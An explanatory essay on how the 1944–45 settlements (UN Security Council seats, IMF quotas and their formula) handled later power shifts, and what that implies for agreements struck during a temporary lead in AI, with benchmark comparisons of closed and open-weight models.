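# Building adjustment to future power shifts into settlements reached during a temporary AI lead

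## What did the settlements of 1945 fix, and what did they leave adjustable?

In international politics, a settlement is an agreement that allocates votes, seats, rights or benefits among powers and is expected by its makers to last. The best-known modern examples date from 1944 and 1945, when the countries winning the Second World War founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the United Nations. All three still operate, and many of the founders' rules about who makes decisions still apply.

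Artificial intelligence could produce a similar moment. A state or company might pull ahead of its rivals, expect them to catch up, and set rules for everyone before they do. A temporary lead is an advantage like this one, which its holder or its rivals expect to shrink. The rules would eventually have to cope with a rising actor, a state or firm whose relative power grows after the settlement. In *Research note on the UN Charter*, a short study for the research group Forethought, van der Merwe and Hadshar look at the UN's origins because many people expect advanced AI to lead to some kind of international agreement. They call their conclusions tentative, but their chronology is a good place to start.

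### A year of conferences

The planning began long before the conferences. Leo Pasvolsky, an official at the US State Department, started work on a postwar organisation in 1939. A subcommittee began intensive work in 1942 and met 45 times in nine months. By the end of December 1943, the Americans had a draft with a small council, a veto for the great powers, an assembly of all nations, a secretariat and a court. British and American officials also exchanged monetary proposals for two years, as the Council on Foreign Relations recounts in *Best Decision*.

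The first settlement was reached at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, where some seven hundred delegates and experts from forty-four nations gathered on 1 July 1944. Three weeks later they had charters for the IMF, which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and for the World Bank, which lends for reconstruction and development. In *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (1993) describes the terms as a bargain that Britain and the United States largely made between themselves. He also argues that American power explains why the postwar economy was open but does not explain its particular rules, because a range of designs would have been compatible with American interests.

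The "Big Four" (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China) met at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October 1944. They agreed on the outline of the United Nations, including the make-up and powers of its Security Council. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin committed the Soviet Union to joining and demanded a veto for the great powers. Little of importance remained to be decided when the San Francisco conference opened on 25 April. Smaller countries could propose amendments, but any of the Big Four could block them. Campaigning groups won a commission on human rights and the addition of the word "education", but the great powers ignored them on security and the veto.

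Germany surrendered during the San Francisco conference. Fifty nations signed the UN Charter there on 26 June 1945, just under a year after the Bretton Woods conference opened, and the Charter took effect on 24 October.

### Five names and a list of quotas

The Security Council is the UN's organ for war and peace, and its decisions bind every member. The founders gave permanent seats to five countries by name: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose seat Russia now holds), Britain, China and France. Six other countries served two-year terms. Procedural decisions needed any seven of the eleven votes. Every other decision needed seven votes that included all five permanent members, so any one of the five could block it, a power called the veto. A permanent seat is a *fixed share*, meaning a vote or seat that belongs to a named member and changes only by amendment. France, for example, keeps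 its seat and its veto whatever happens to the French economy.

Amending the Charter is hard because each of the same five countries can block it. Under Article 108, part of the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, including every permanent member of the Security Council. Article 109 allows for a conference to review the whole Charter, but its recommendations need the same five ratifications. In 1965, members enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen by adding four non-permanent seats, and raised the required majority from seven votes to nine. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, the nine votes must still include those of all five permanent members on everything except procedure.

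By contrast, the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945, U.S. Statutes at Large) gave each member a quota that determined how much it paid in, how much it could borrow and how many votes it had. Every member had 250 votes, plus one more for each $100,000 of its quota. The five members with the largest quotas, whichever countries those were, each appointed a director to the Fund's board.

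In 1944 the two methods selected the same countries. The table lists the six largest quotas from Bretton Woods and the share of the vote each would have carried if all forty-four countries assigned quotas there had joined.

| Country | IMF quota, 1944 (US$ million) | Share of IMF votes | Permanent seat on the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,750 | 28.0% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1,300 | 13.4% | Yes |
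| Soviet Union | 1,200 | 12.4% | Yes |
| China | 550 | 5.8% | Yes |
| France | 450 | 4.8% | Yes |
| India | 400 | 4.3% | No |

The Soviet Union then stayed out of the Fund, so India moved up from sixth to fifth on the list and gained the right to appoint a director. This required no amendment. No such change could have happened on the Security Council. Later quota changes went further: Japan, an enemy state in 1945, now has the second-largest vote in the Fund but still has no permanent seat on the Council.

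The IMF's rules allowed quotas to change through a *review clause*, a provision that the parties will reconsider the terms at a stated time. The Fund had to review all quotas every five years and propose an adjustment if it thought one appropriate. Any change required four-fifths of the total vote, and no member's quota could change without that member's consent. The consent rule protected the dollar amount of a member's quota but not its share of the vote, which would fall if other quotas grew. Other quotas could grow only with the four-fifths majority, though, so any member with more than a fifth of the votes could block such increases by itself. On the 1944 figures, only the United States had that many votes.

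So the United States also had a veto in the Fund, though it came from the American share of the votes and was not granted explicitly, as the Charter's was. The United States still has that veto. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) puts the American share at 16.5 percent, which would have been too small to block a decision under the original rule but is enough now that the required majority is 85 percent.

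### Other ways to provide for change

A named seat and a reviewable quota are only two of the possibilities. The IMF's first Articles contain small working examples of several others.

A *formula-based share* is a vote or seat calculated from measured quantities such as output or use. When the early IMF voted on whether to waive its lending conditions or cut off a borrower, a member gained one vote for every $400,000 of its currency that other members had bought, net, and lost one for every $400,000 of other currencies that it had bought. This shifted influence from debtors to creditors without negotiation. By contrast, members decide quotas by vote, although a formula now guides the decision.

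A *sunset clause* ends an arrangement at a stated time unless the parties renew it. In an emergency, the IMF's directors could suspend some of the Fund's rules by unanimous vote, but the suspension ended after 120 days unless the governors appointed by member governments extended it by a four-fifths majority.

An *interim agreement* is a first agreement that commits its parties to negotiate a definitive one. The countries that founded Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, signed one in 1964 and left the permanent terms to a later conference.

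The *default outcome* is what applies if the parties fail to agree on a change. It affects who is under pressure to reach agreement, even when two provisions seem equally firm about the duty to negotiate. A new IMF member had to agree with the Fund on an official exchange value for its currency. If they could not agree by the deadline, the country counted as having withdrawn, so a country that wanted to stay in had a strong reason to compromise. In a quota review, however, the old quotas stand if the members cannot agree, so a member that likes its present share loses nothing by holding out.

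### The balance of power on the day of signing

The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whose theory Ikenberry summarises, held that an international order reflects the distribution of material power among states, that this distribution shifts over time, and that the mismatch eventually leads to a major war and a new order. Even if he was wrong about war, the mismatch is hard to correct, because a settlement reflects the balance of power when it was signed, and the members it favours usually hold the votes needed to change it. Colodenco and colleagues quote Paulo Nogueira Batista Jr., a former IMF executive director, as saying that "veto power is used to protect veto power."

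The gap between a country's share of IMF votes and its share of world output can grow large. In 2025 China produced 19.6 percent of world output and Japan 3.3 percent, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which uses purchasing power parity to adjust for price differences between countries. Yet China has 6.08 percent of the votes and Japan has 6.14 percent. Relative to the size of its economy, Japan has about six times China's voting weight.

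The gap between China's share of world output and its share of votes remains when output is measured in current US dollars. *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) uses this measure and puts China's share of output at 17.7 percent in 2024, up from 3.6 percent in 2000. On its figures, no other member has so wide a gap. The report also finds that China has contributed more money where the institutions have allowed it, mostly where extra money brings few or no extra votes, so an unwillingness to pay for a larger quota does not by itself explain the gap. China's dissatisfaction with its share is also a widely cited reason why it led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016, where it has 26.4 percent of the votes and the United States is not a member.

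China's current 6.08 percent of the IMF vote looks even stranger next to the quotas set at Bretton Woods in 1944, which would have given it 5.8 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the original quota went to the Republic of China, whose government lost the mainland in 1949 and held the IMF seat until 1980, and because China's share fell a long way and then recovered. China reached third place only through reforms that followed the financial crisis of 2008–2009.

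The complaint persists. In September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that "there must be a redistribution of power" and said reform was essential at the Security Council and the Bretton Woods institutions (Louis 2026, *Changed economic equation calls for redistribution of power in multilateral systems*).

### A shorter clock

A state or company leading in AI would face the same design choices with much less time. Nobody knows how long its lead would last, but if it lasted several months, the leader might have to draft and agree on terms in less time than the State Department's subcommittee needed for a first draft. Those terms could then stay in force for decades, as the Charter has, largely unaltered, since 1945.

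Power might also shift faster than the IMF's founders allowed for. China took about 25 years to go from 3.6 to 17.7 percent of world output, and a review every five years is frequent enough to follow a change at that speed, if the members want to. The lead in AI could conceivably change hands between one review and the next.

The founders of 1945 did face one shift as sudden as that. On 16 July, twenty days after the Charter was signed in San Francisco, the United States tested the first atomic bomb. The Charter does not mention atomic weapons. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, but the plan failed that December against Soviet opposition.

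## Why would a leader share future power while it is still ahead?

The settlements of 1944 and 1945 gave the United States large advantages, but they also gave other countries votes, vetoes and seats that Washington could later find inconvenient. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) gives the best-known explanation of why a country at the height of its power would agree to this. It compares the settlements that followed great wars in 1815, 1919 and 1945.

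### A bargain at the peak

Ikenberry's argument begins after a major war has destroyed the old rules and left one state much stronger than the rest. The winner can dominate the others by using its strength to prevail in one dispute after another, withdraw and leave them to their quarrels, or try to turn its position into an order that they will accept and keep.

The third course appeals to a winner that does not expect its advantage to last. Jervis, Nau and Schweller argue over the book in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, a 2002 exchange of letters. Nau quotes the book's central claim about motive, which is that the leading state is "sitting on a declining power base" and that institutions can preserve its benefits for longer than its power alone would.

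Weaker states have to want the bargain too. They fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them, so it offers to act through common rules, give them a say and stay involved. In return, they accept the rules, including the large role these give the leader. The leader gives up some immediate gains in exchange for rules that will still favour it when it can no longer impose them. The surviving American veto at the IMF is an example.

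Ikenberry compares this kind of settlement to a constitution. Under a constitution, a party that loses an election can accept the loss because the winner's gains are limited and temporary. An international order that constrains winners in the same way "limits the returns to power", in his phrase, and gives losers less reason to fight it.

Ikenberry acknowledges that if weaker states also expect the leader to decline, they might do better to wait and negotiate when they are stronger. He answers that a very unequal distribution of power makes both sides keener to settle, because the weak have more to fear in the meantime and the leader can offer more. He adds that democracies make more believable partners, since other governments can watch their decisions and lobby to change them. Both conditions were strongest in 1945. In 1815 a proposed general guarantee of security failed, mainly because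 the largely undemocratic states involved could not bind themselves. In 1919 a bargain was within reach, and Ikenberry blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power.

### Did the rules restrain the United States?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and security, doubt much of this. They think the United States restrained itself after World War II more because of the Soviet threat than because of any institution, and that institutions do little to constrain powerful states.

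Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, is sceptical that institutions can bind a dominant state. He thinks an institution controlled by a strong state can bind weak states, but one independent of strong states has no way to bind those states. Glaser (2019) explains why a state may break an agreement even though doing so damages its reputation. If the stakes are high enough, the gain outweighs the damage, especially as states tend to give the future less weight than the present. Weak states also most need protection when the stakes are this high.

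Glaser's most telling example of a rising actor is West Germany. After the Second World War, British and French leaders expected it to recover its strength. They did not believe that a purely European institution could restrain it once it had recovered, so they wanted American power in Europe instead. Glaser thinks the shared Soviet threat explains most of the cohesion of NATO, the military alliance formed in 1949.

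NATO's history also casts doubt on Ikenberry's argument. The historian Trachtenberg (2025), in *The “Rules-Based International Order”*, finds that the alliance did little to limit American freedom of action. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–1962, the United States was ready to act without Britain and France and had set up a separate military command in Europe to do so. European governments did sometimes block American plans, but Trachtenberg attributes this to Washington's need for them as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, which meant it could not simply dictate to them. West Germany, for example, helped defeat a demand for its own rapid rearmament in 1950, when it was neither a NATO member nor an independent state. Trachtenberg accepts, however, that NATO made it harder for the Americans to leave.

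The Soviet threat explains NATO much better than it explains the conferences of 1944, where the Americans were negotiating with the Soviet Union as an ally. But President Roosevelt's wartime plans do not look much like Ikenberry's bargain either, because he wanted to share power mostly with states that already had a lot of it. In 1942 he told the Soviet foreign minister that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and possibly China should act as the world's policemen. All other countries would disarm, and any that threatened the peace would face blockade and then bombing.

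Ikenberry's main reply is that the Western alliances did not weaken in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Several realists had predicted that they would, as they should have if the Soviet threat had held them together. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* attributes their persistence to the binding effect of institutions. Schweller argues instead that the allies trusted the United States because it had little history of conquest, and that the institutions lasted because this trust did.

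Robert Jervis takes a middle position. He agrees with Schweller that a great power will break the rules when its leaders judge that its interests require it, but adds that institutions may already have changed what those leaders want or what means they have. He argues that Germany has no nuclear weapons largely because NATO had met many of its needs for security and status. Schweller proposed a test of this idea. If institutions shape what governments want, states should depart from the rules less often over time, even while the leader declines.

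American policy has not gone that way. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits the argument of *After Victory* in light of the Iraq War, China's rise and the first Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. Trachtenberg describes the second Trump administration as rejecting the idea of such an order.

The realists seem to be right to doubt that rules restrain a leader, since the rules did not stop the United States from acting alone when the stakes were high. But a leader still has a motive to make a settlement, because a rule can preserve its influence without restraining it, as long as the rule is hard for others to change. The realist criticism does cast doubt on whether the weaker side would get the restraint it was promised. This is a commitment problem, because the leader may later have both the power and the motive to break its word.

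### When waiting pays

The leader in Ikenberry's account expects to decline, and it would choose differently if it expected something else. In an invented example, a leading state without a settlement would get 60 percent of whatever is at stake this year and 40 percent in every later year. A permanent deal at 50 percent is better for it than waiting. Its rivals would eventually do better without the deal, so they need another reason to accept, such as avoiding the losses of a long contest or fear of what the leader might do this year.

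Now suppose the lead compounds, meaning that being ahead helps the leader get further ahead, and that its share will rise to 90 percent. The same deal would leave it 40 points worse off each year. It would have no reason to sign unless the terms were close to what it could soon take anyway.

The leader may prefer waiting to the deal even if it is not sure that its lead will compound. Suppose the deal offers it 50 percent, while waiting gives it a one-in-five chance of ending with 90 percent and a four-in-five chance of ending with 40. Waiting also yields 50 percent on average. If the chance of ending with 90 percent is above one in five, waiting looks better, unless the leader dislikes risk or expects heavy losses from the contest.

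When American officials negotiated the interim Intelsat agreement of 1964, they expected their country's lead in satellites to shrink, so they were in the position Ikenberry describes. It is much less clear whether the leaders in AI are in the same position.

### How far ahead the AI leaders are

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines many results into an Intelligence Index. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the index scores for late October, shortly after the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives figures for early December. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, while the best American models are closed.

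Points on an index are hard to interpret, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, converts the gap into time. He finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached a given open-weight model's score, using another Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates the average lag on its own capabilities index.

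| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 23 October 2026 | 5 points | Willison |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Kimi K3.1 Pro, 23 October 2026 | 3 points | Willison |
| Top closed models over Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 December 2026 | 11 to 12 points | EconoTimes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
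| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, behind the best closed models, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points on Epoch's index | Epoch AI |

The leading American firms are close together. In October, the Chinese model Kimi scored higher than the best models then available from OpenAI and Google. Kimi also led the open-weight models, so the same figures measure both the gap between America and China and the gap between closed and open models. The American lead belongs to a few companies that keep their models closed, while the best American open-weight model is about three months behind Kimi.

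These gaps also change quickly. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, reported that Artificial Analysis expected Kimi's release to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. Within six weeks of the launch, the gap was back to 11 or 12 points because newer closed models had moved ahead. Similarly, Raschka's estimate of Kimi's lag rose from 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, to 93 days on 3 December, only because 29 days had passed.

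The lag looks fairly steady over longer periods. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put it at three months and about 7 points, so the averages show no sign that open models are catching up. Open models have come close before, though. *Are open models catching up*, from SemiAnalysis, rescales each period's tests so that the best result is 100. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by December 2024 China's DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o.

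All of these figures cover models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lead could be longer than 93 days. Benchmarks with public test data may also understate the lead. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months where the test data was public and by eight to ten months where it was private.

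The indexes also leave out computing power. A company that can run ten times as many copies of its model, or train the next one sooner, is more powerful than a rival with an equally good model. The indexes don't show how a follower caught up, either. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Moonshot attributes the leap in its earlier model, Kimi K3, to original design, and 佘 notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. The dispute matters for forecasts because a leader whose rivals depended on its public models could lengthen its lead by not releasing the next one.

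### Could a lead of three months become permanent?

A lead in AI can compound in ordinary ways. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. More users would provide more feedback and more revenue to invest. These advantages could widen the gap while still leaving rivals able to catch up.

The stronger argument concerns an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress speeds up dramatically. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The project's board would decide whose instructions the AGI followed. If the AGI quickly led to far more capable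 systems, the board would control those too. It might then be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries and prevent rivals from developing similar systems. Nobody could force the board to hand power back, though it could choose to. Forethought presents this as speculative work in progress and lists other outcomes, including one in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up.

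A short lead could matter this much because the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability when progress speeds up. At present, a lag of four months corresponds to about 8 points on Epoch's index. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a rival still four months behind would trail by about 80 points. A leader therefore cannot tell from a steady lag in 2026 whether its advantage will shrink or compound.

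For the lead to become lasting dominance, several other things would have to be true. The leader would have to keep progressing until its advantage was decisive, since an early plateau would give the others time to catch up. It could not rely heavily on outsiders who might withhold their help, such as the makers of advanced chips. Rivals would have to fail to steal or copy the model, and the leader's systems would have to do what the leader wanted.

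Governments would also have to fail to intervene in time. Forethought considers a private company the least likely candidate for world government, because its home state can monitor it and seize it by force. A project run by one government would face foreign states that could threaten war or cut off chipmaking components unless it gave them access. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop.

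That list is demanding, and the measured gaps are relevant to very little of it. But waiting can appeal to a leader even if it thinks the outcome is unlikely. In the invented example, a one-in-five chance was enough to make waiting as attractive as a deal that gave the leader half.

But waiting also carries risks. Forethought expects that countries outside the project would be more likely to steal the model, take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes if they feared permanent domination. If the prospect of these responses took ten points off what the leader could expect from waiting, the break-even chance would rise from one in five to two in five. Rivals that can make a bid for dominance riskier therefore give the leader more reason to share power, much as the Europeans' usefulness against the Soviet Union gave them influence in Washington.

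The best time for a bargain is while the leader is ahead and still unsure whether its advantage will compound or its rivals will catch up. Its forecast will probably become firmer as automated research either speeds up or stalls. After that, the leader has little reason to offer anything if it knows its advantage is compounding, and little left to trade if its rivals have caught up.

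## Did the IMF's quota formula keep votes in line with economic weight?

A formula could let a settlement adjust to shifts in power without a new political bargain each time. The IMF has had a quota formula since its foundation, but its members have always treated the results as advice, and votes in the Fund have moved far from those results. The problem stems partly from the first version, which its author wrote to justify quotas his superiors had already chosen.

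### A formula built backwards

In *The Bretton Woods Debates*, Mikesell (1994) describes writing the formula as a young economist at the US Treasury. The first full American plan for the Fund, in April 1942, had only listed factors that might determine quotas, such as gold holdings, national income, trade and population. Using assumed weights, it gave the United States 61 percent of the total. Mikesell doubts that Harry Dexter White, the Treasury official who wrote the plan, wanted such a large share. White had in mind an American quota of $2.5 billion to $3 billion, because the Treasury could pay that much from an existing fund without asking Congress.

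In mid-April 1943 White gave Mikesell quota targets. Out of a total of about $10 billion, the United States was to have about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less than the Soviet Union. President Roosevelt and the secretary of state had already agreed on this ranking of the four main allies. White left the weights to Mikesell and said he did not care where France ranked.

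After four days and dozens of trials on a desk calculator, Mikesell had a formula that met most of the targets:

quota = (0.02Y + 0.05R + 0.10M + 0.10V) × (1 + X/Y)

Y is national income, R is reserves of gold and dollars, M is average imports, V is the largest variation in exports, and X is average exports. Broadly, income and reserves indicate how much a country can pay in, while imports and unstable exports indicate how much it may need to borrow.

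National income needed the largest weight in the formula, because no other formula came close to White's ranking, but it was also the least reliable figure. Only the United States and Britain had official statistics, so Mikesell estimated the rest from wage rates, family spending and tax data, and he admits to "a certain amount of freedom" in his estimates. He put China's income at $12 billion and the Soviet Union's at $32 billion. The formula counted two percent of national income, so these guesses account for $240 million of China's $350 million quota and $640 million of the Soviet Union's $763 million. Raising either guess by $10 billion would have added about $200 million to that country's quota.

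| Country | White's target, April 1943 | Result of the formula (US$ million) | Quota adopted in 1944 (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $2.9 billion | 2,900 | 2,750 |
| United Kingdom | About half the American quota | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Soviet Union | Just under the British quota | 763 | 1,200 |
| China | Somewhat less than the Soviet quota | 350 | 550 |
| France | None | 700 to 800 | 450 |

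The total for all countries fell from $10.1 billion under the formula to $8.8 billion in the final list. The Soviet and Chinese quotas still rose by 57 percent each, while France's was at least a third lower than its formula figure.

The formula did not work for France. To get France's quota below China's, Mikesell would have had to assume that French national income was less than half of Britain's, when the available information pointed to at least two-thirds. The Treasury's first memorandum on the formula covered eleven countries and left France out. By January 1944 officials had stopped trying to get the ranking they wanted from the formula. They raised China's quota to $600 million and set France's at $500 million.

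At Bretton Woods, Fred Vinson, who chaired the quota committee, handed out a list of quotas without the formula. More than half the delegates present objected to their own quotas, and several demanded to know how the Americans had reached them. Vinson turned to Mikesell, who gave a "rambling twenty-minute seminar" on the relevant factors but, on White's instructions, did not reveal the formula. The Canadian delegate, who had agreed beforehand to support the list, then moved to accept it.

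Pierre Mendès France, the head of the French delegation, confronted Mikesell and asked how France could rank below China. Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, explained that Roosevelt had promised China the fourth-largest quota. Mendès France was furious, but the French quota stayed at $450 million.

### The adjustment rule that disappeared

White's draft of July 1943 contained a much stronger provision for change than the one the Fund adopted. After three years, and every five years after that, the Fund would have adjusted quotas by the formula, using the latest data. Changing the formula would have required four-fifths of the votes. A member could refuse an increase in its quota, but apparently not a cut.

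Under the July draft, if the members could not agree, quotas changed according to the formula, whereas under the Articles of 1944 the old quotas stayed in place. The United States could have used its veto under the draft to block a change to the formula, which would have helped to keep the adjustments going, but under the adopted Articles it can block the adjustments themselves.

The rule was dropped within nine months. American officials discussed the formula that September and October with a British team under the economist John Maynard Keynes. The U.S. State Department's *Joint Minutes of the Meeting of U.S. and U.K. Experts* (1943) define the agreed formula by its results. It was to "give the United States a quota not to exceed $3 billion" and Britain about $1.3 billion, with a tenth of all quotas set aside for equitable adjustments. The two sides recorded this in separate minutes because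 they thought it unsuitable for a document they might later publish. Because the formula was defined by the quotas it should give two countries in 1943, it was no guide to what their quotas should be in 1948.

In April 1944 the American and British experts published a joint statement of principles for the Fund. It provided only that members could revise quotas from time to time, with a four-fifths vote and the consent of any member whose quota would change. The conference in July added the requirement to review quotas every five years.

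It is unclear why the negotiators gave up the automatic rule. Vinson told the conference that they had to discard the formula because no choice of base period would be fair to every country. Mikesell rejects this account, because the Treasury's list had started from the formula and the committee changed most of the figures only slightly. The quotas suggest a simpler explanation, which is that an automatic rule was hard to combine with quotas that the formula did not support. On the 1943 data, a first adjustment under the formula would have cut China's share of all quotas from about 6 percent to between 3 and 4 percent, breaking Roosevelt's promise to China after three years, and would have raised France's share from about 5 percent to 7 or more. An automatic rule was also hard to combine with a formula that most delegates were not supposed to see.

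### Quotas by agreement

The Fund went on using versions of the original formula for decades. For its ninth general review it applied one based mostly on data from 1985:

quota = (0.01Y + 0.025R + 0.05P + 0.2276VC) × (1 + C/Y)

Here Y is gross domestic product (GDP), R is reserves, P is current payments to other countries, C is current receipts from them, and VC is the variability of those receipts. The formula has the same structure as in 1943, but the weights on income, reserves and payments are exactly half the original weights. By then the Fund also had four other formulas with different weights, and it used its judgement to choose among them.

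For the largest members, political agreements often overrode all five formulas. Buira gives several examples in *The Governance of the International Monetary Fund*. In the ninth review, Germany and Japan received equal quotas, although Japan's economy was then twice the size of Germany's. Britain and France also received equal quotas, both larger than Italy's, although Italy's economy was larger than Britain's. After China regained Hong Kong, its quota rose to 6,369.2 million special drawing rights (SDRs, the Fund's reserve asset and unit of account), exactly equal to Canada's.

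Smaller members had less success updating their quotas. In 1999 Belgium's quota was 52 percent larger than Brazil's, though Brazil's economy was almost three times as large as Belgium's at market exchange rates and more than four times as large after adjusting for price differences.

### The formula since 2008

In 2008 the members agreed on a single new formula, the first change in more than 25 years. It has four variables, each of which measures a country's share of the world total:

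calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The GDP term is a three-year average of output, weighted 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity. Openness is a country's current payments to the rest of the world plus its current receipts, averaged over five years. Variability measures how far those receipts plus net capital flows deviate from their trend over 13 years. Reserves are a twelve-month average of official holdings.

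The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the gap between large and small countries. If one country's weighted total is 100 times another's, raising both to the power of 0.95 reduces the ratio to about 79 to 1. The Fund then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent.

The formula yields a *calculated share* for each member. A member's *actual share* is the part of total quotas it holds, which changes only when the members agree to change it. Colodenco and colleagues compare the two for 190 members, using data up to 2022. For 142 members, the gap is no more than 0.1 percentage points. China's actual share is 8.21 points below its calculated share, a gap more than nine times as large as that of India, the next most underrepresented member. The United States holds 2.65 points more than the formula yields, Japan 2.13 and France 1.30.

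The Fund distributes 5.502 percent of all votes equally among its 190 members, as basic votes, and the other 94.498 percent in proportion to quotas. Each country's basic votes come to about 0.03 percent of the total. A calculated quota share of 14.78 percent would therefore give the United States about 14.0 percent of the votes (94.498 percent of 14.78, plus 0.03).

| | United States | China | Japan |
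|---|---|---|---|
| Actual quota share | 17.43% | 6.40% | 6.47% |
| Calculated quota share | 14.78% | 14.61% | 4.34% |
| Votes held | 16.5% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Votes if all quotas followed the formula | 13.99% | 13.84% | 4.1% |
| Votes if only a 50% increase in quotas followed the formula | 15.7% | 8.7% | 5.5% |

If all quotas followed the formula, China would have almost as many votes as the United States, and neither would have the 15 percent needed for a veto. The United States would lose its current veto, which it can use to stop the other members from applying the formula.

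### Three ways to distribute an increase

In practice, members' shares shift only when the Fund creates new quotas to raise more money and distributes them differently from the old ones. It does not take existing quotas from some members and give them to others.

An *equiproportional* increase raises every quota by the same percentage, so no member's share changes. A *selective* increase distributes new quotas according to the calculated shares, which moves every member's actual share part of the way towards its calculated one. An *ad hoc* increase goes to one country or a chosen group on some other basis, such as GDP alone or a political agreement. Colodenco and colleagues report that equiproportional increases have made up about 70 percent of the total on average, and that the Fund has favoured ad hoc increases over selective ones for much of the rest.

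The sixteenth general review, which ended in December 2023, raised quotas by 50 percent. Every member's quota rose by the same proportion, so their shares stayed the same. Earlier increases in recent decades had normally come with at least some redistribution.

If the Fund had distributed that increase entirely by the formula, China's vote would have risen from 6.1 to 8.7 percent, and the American vote would have fallen to 15.7 percent, still enough for a veto (last row of the table). Bringing the United States below 15 percent would take three increases of that size, all distributed by the formula, assuming that the calculated shares did not change.

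So protecting the veto cannot fully explain why the review moved no shares, because the United States was not the only member that stood to lose. The United States, Japan, the euro area and Britain together hold just over half of all quotas. The formula would reduce the American and Japanese shares, as well as the combined share of the euro area and Britain, which would fall by 4.4 percentage points, more than the American share. Even without American votes, the members that stand to lose could easily assemble the 15 percent needed to stop a realignment.

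Members usually negotiate because the IMF is short of money, and they tend to discuss the formula only once they have decided to raise more. If they can raise the money with an equiproportional increase, the underrepresented countries lose their best opportunity to ask for votes in return.

### Higher thresholds and longer delays

Amendments to the IMF's Articles raised the majority needed for quota changes from 80 to 85 percent, in 1969 for those arising from a general review and in 1978 for all others. Meanwhile, the American share of the votes fell to 17.16 percent by the early 2000s, too small for a veto under the original 80 percent threshold.

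The higher threshold was part of a wider growth in special majorities. At Bretton Woods, delegates proposed special majorities for two kinds of decision, and the Articles they adopted required them for nine. The first amendment raised the number to 18 and the second to 53. Buira attributes the growth to members' desire to protect particular interests, and adds that a special majority often discourages the Fund from discussing a difficult subject. A member can therefore keep its blocking power while its share of the vote falls for decades, if the members keep raising the required majority.

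Small countries lost influence without anyone deciding they should, because the founders gave each member a fixed number of basic votes instead of a fixed percentage of the total. Each member's 250 basic votes, which do not depend on economic size, stayed the same while quotas grew. Buira gives the example of a country with a quota of 10 million SDRs, which had 100 quota votes and 250 basic votes. If all quotas grow tenfold, it has 1,000 quota votes but still 250 basic votes, so the basic share of its vote falls from over 70 percent to 20 percent. Across the whole Fund, basic votes rose from 11.3 percent of the total at the start to a peak of about 16 percent in the late 1950s, as new members joined, and then fell to about 2 percent. A reform adopted in April 2008 and in effect since March 2011 fixed basic votes at 5.502 percent of the total, so growth in quotas can no longer erode their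 share.

The next reform took longer. In December 2010 the governors approved a package that changed the Fund's executive board and eventually made China the third-largest member. The quota increases could not take effect until the board reform did, and the board reform needed acceptance by members with 85 percent of the votes. The US Congress did not approve the package until December 2015. The board reform took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the amendment history in the IMF's current Articles. The delay of just over five years was longer than the interval at which the Fund must review its quotas, so the new shares were already due for another review when they took effect.

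The increase agreed in December 2023 has also been slow to take effect. It needs the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas, so American agreement is again essential. The committee of ministers that advises the Fund's governors was still asking members to complete their domestic approvals without further delay in a statement the IMF (2026) published on 17 April.

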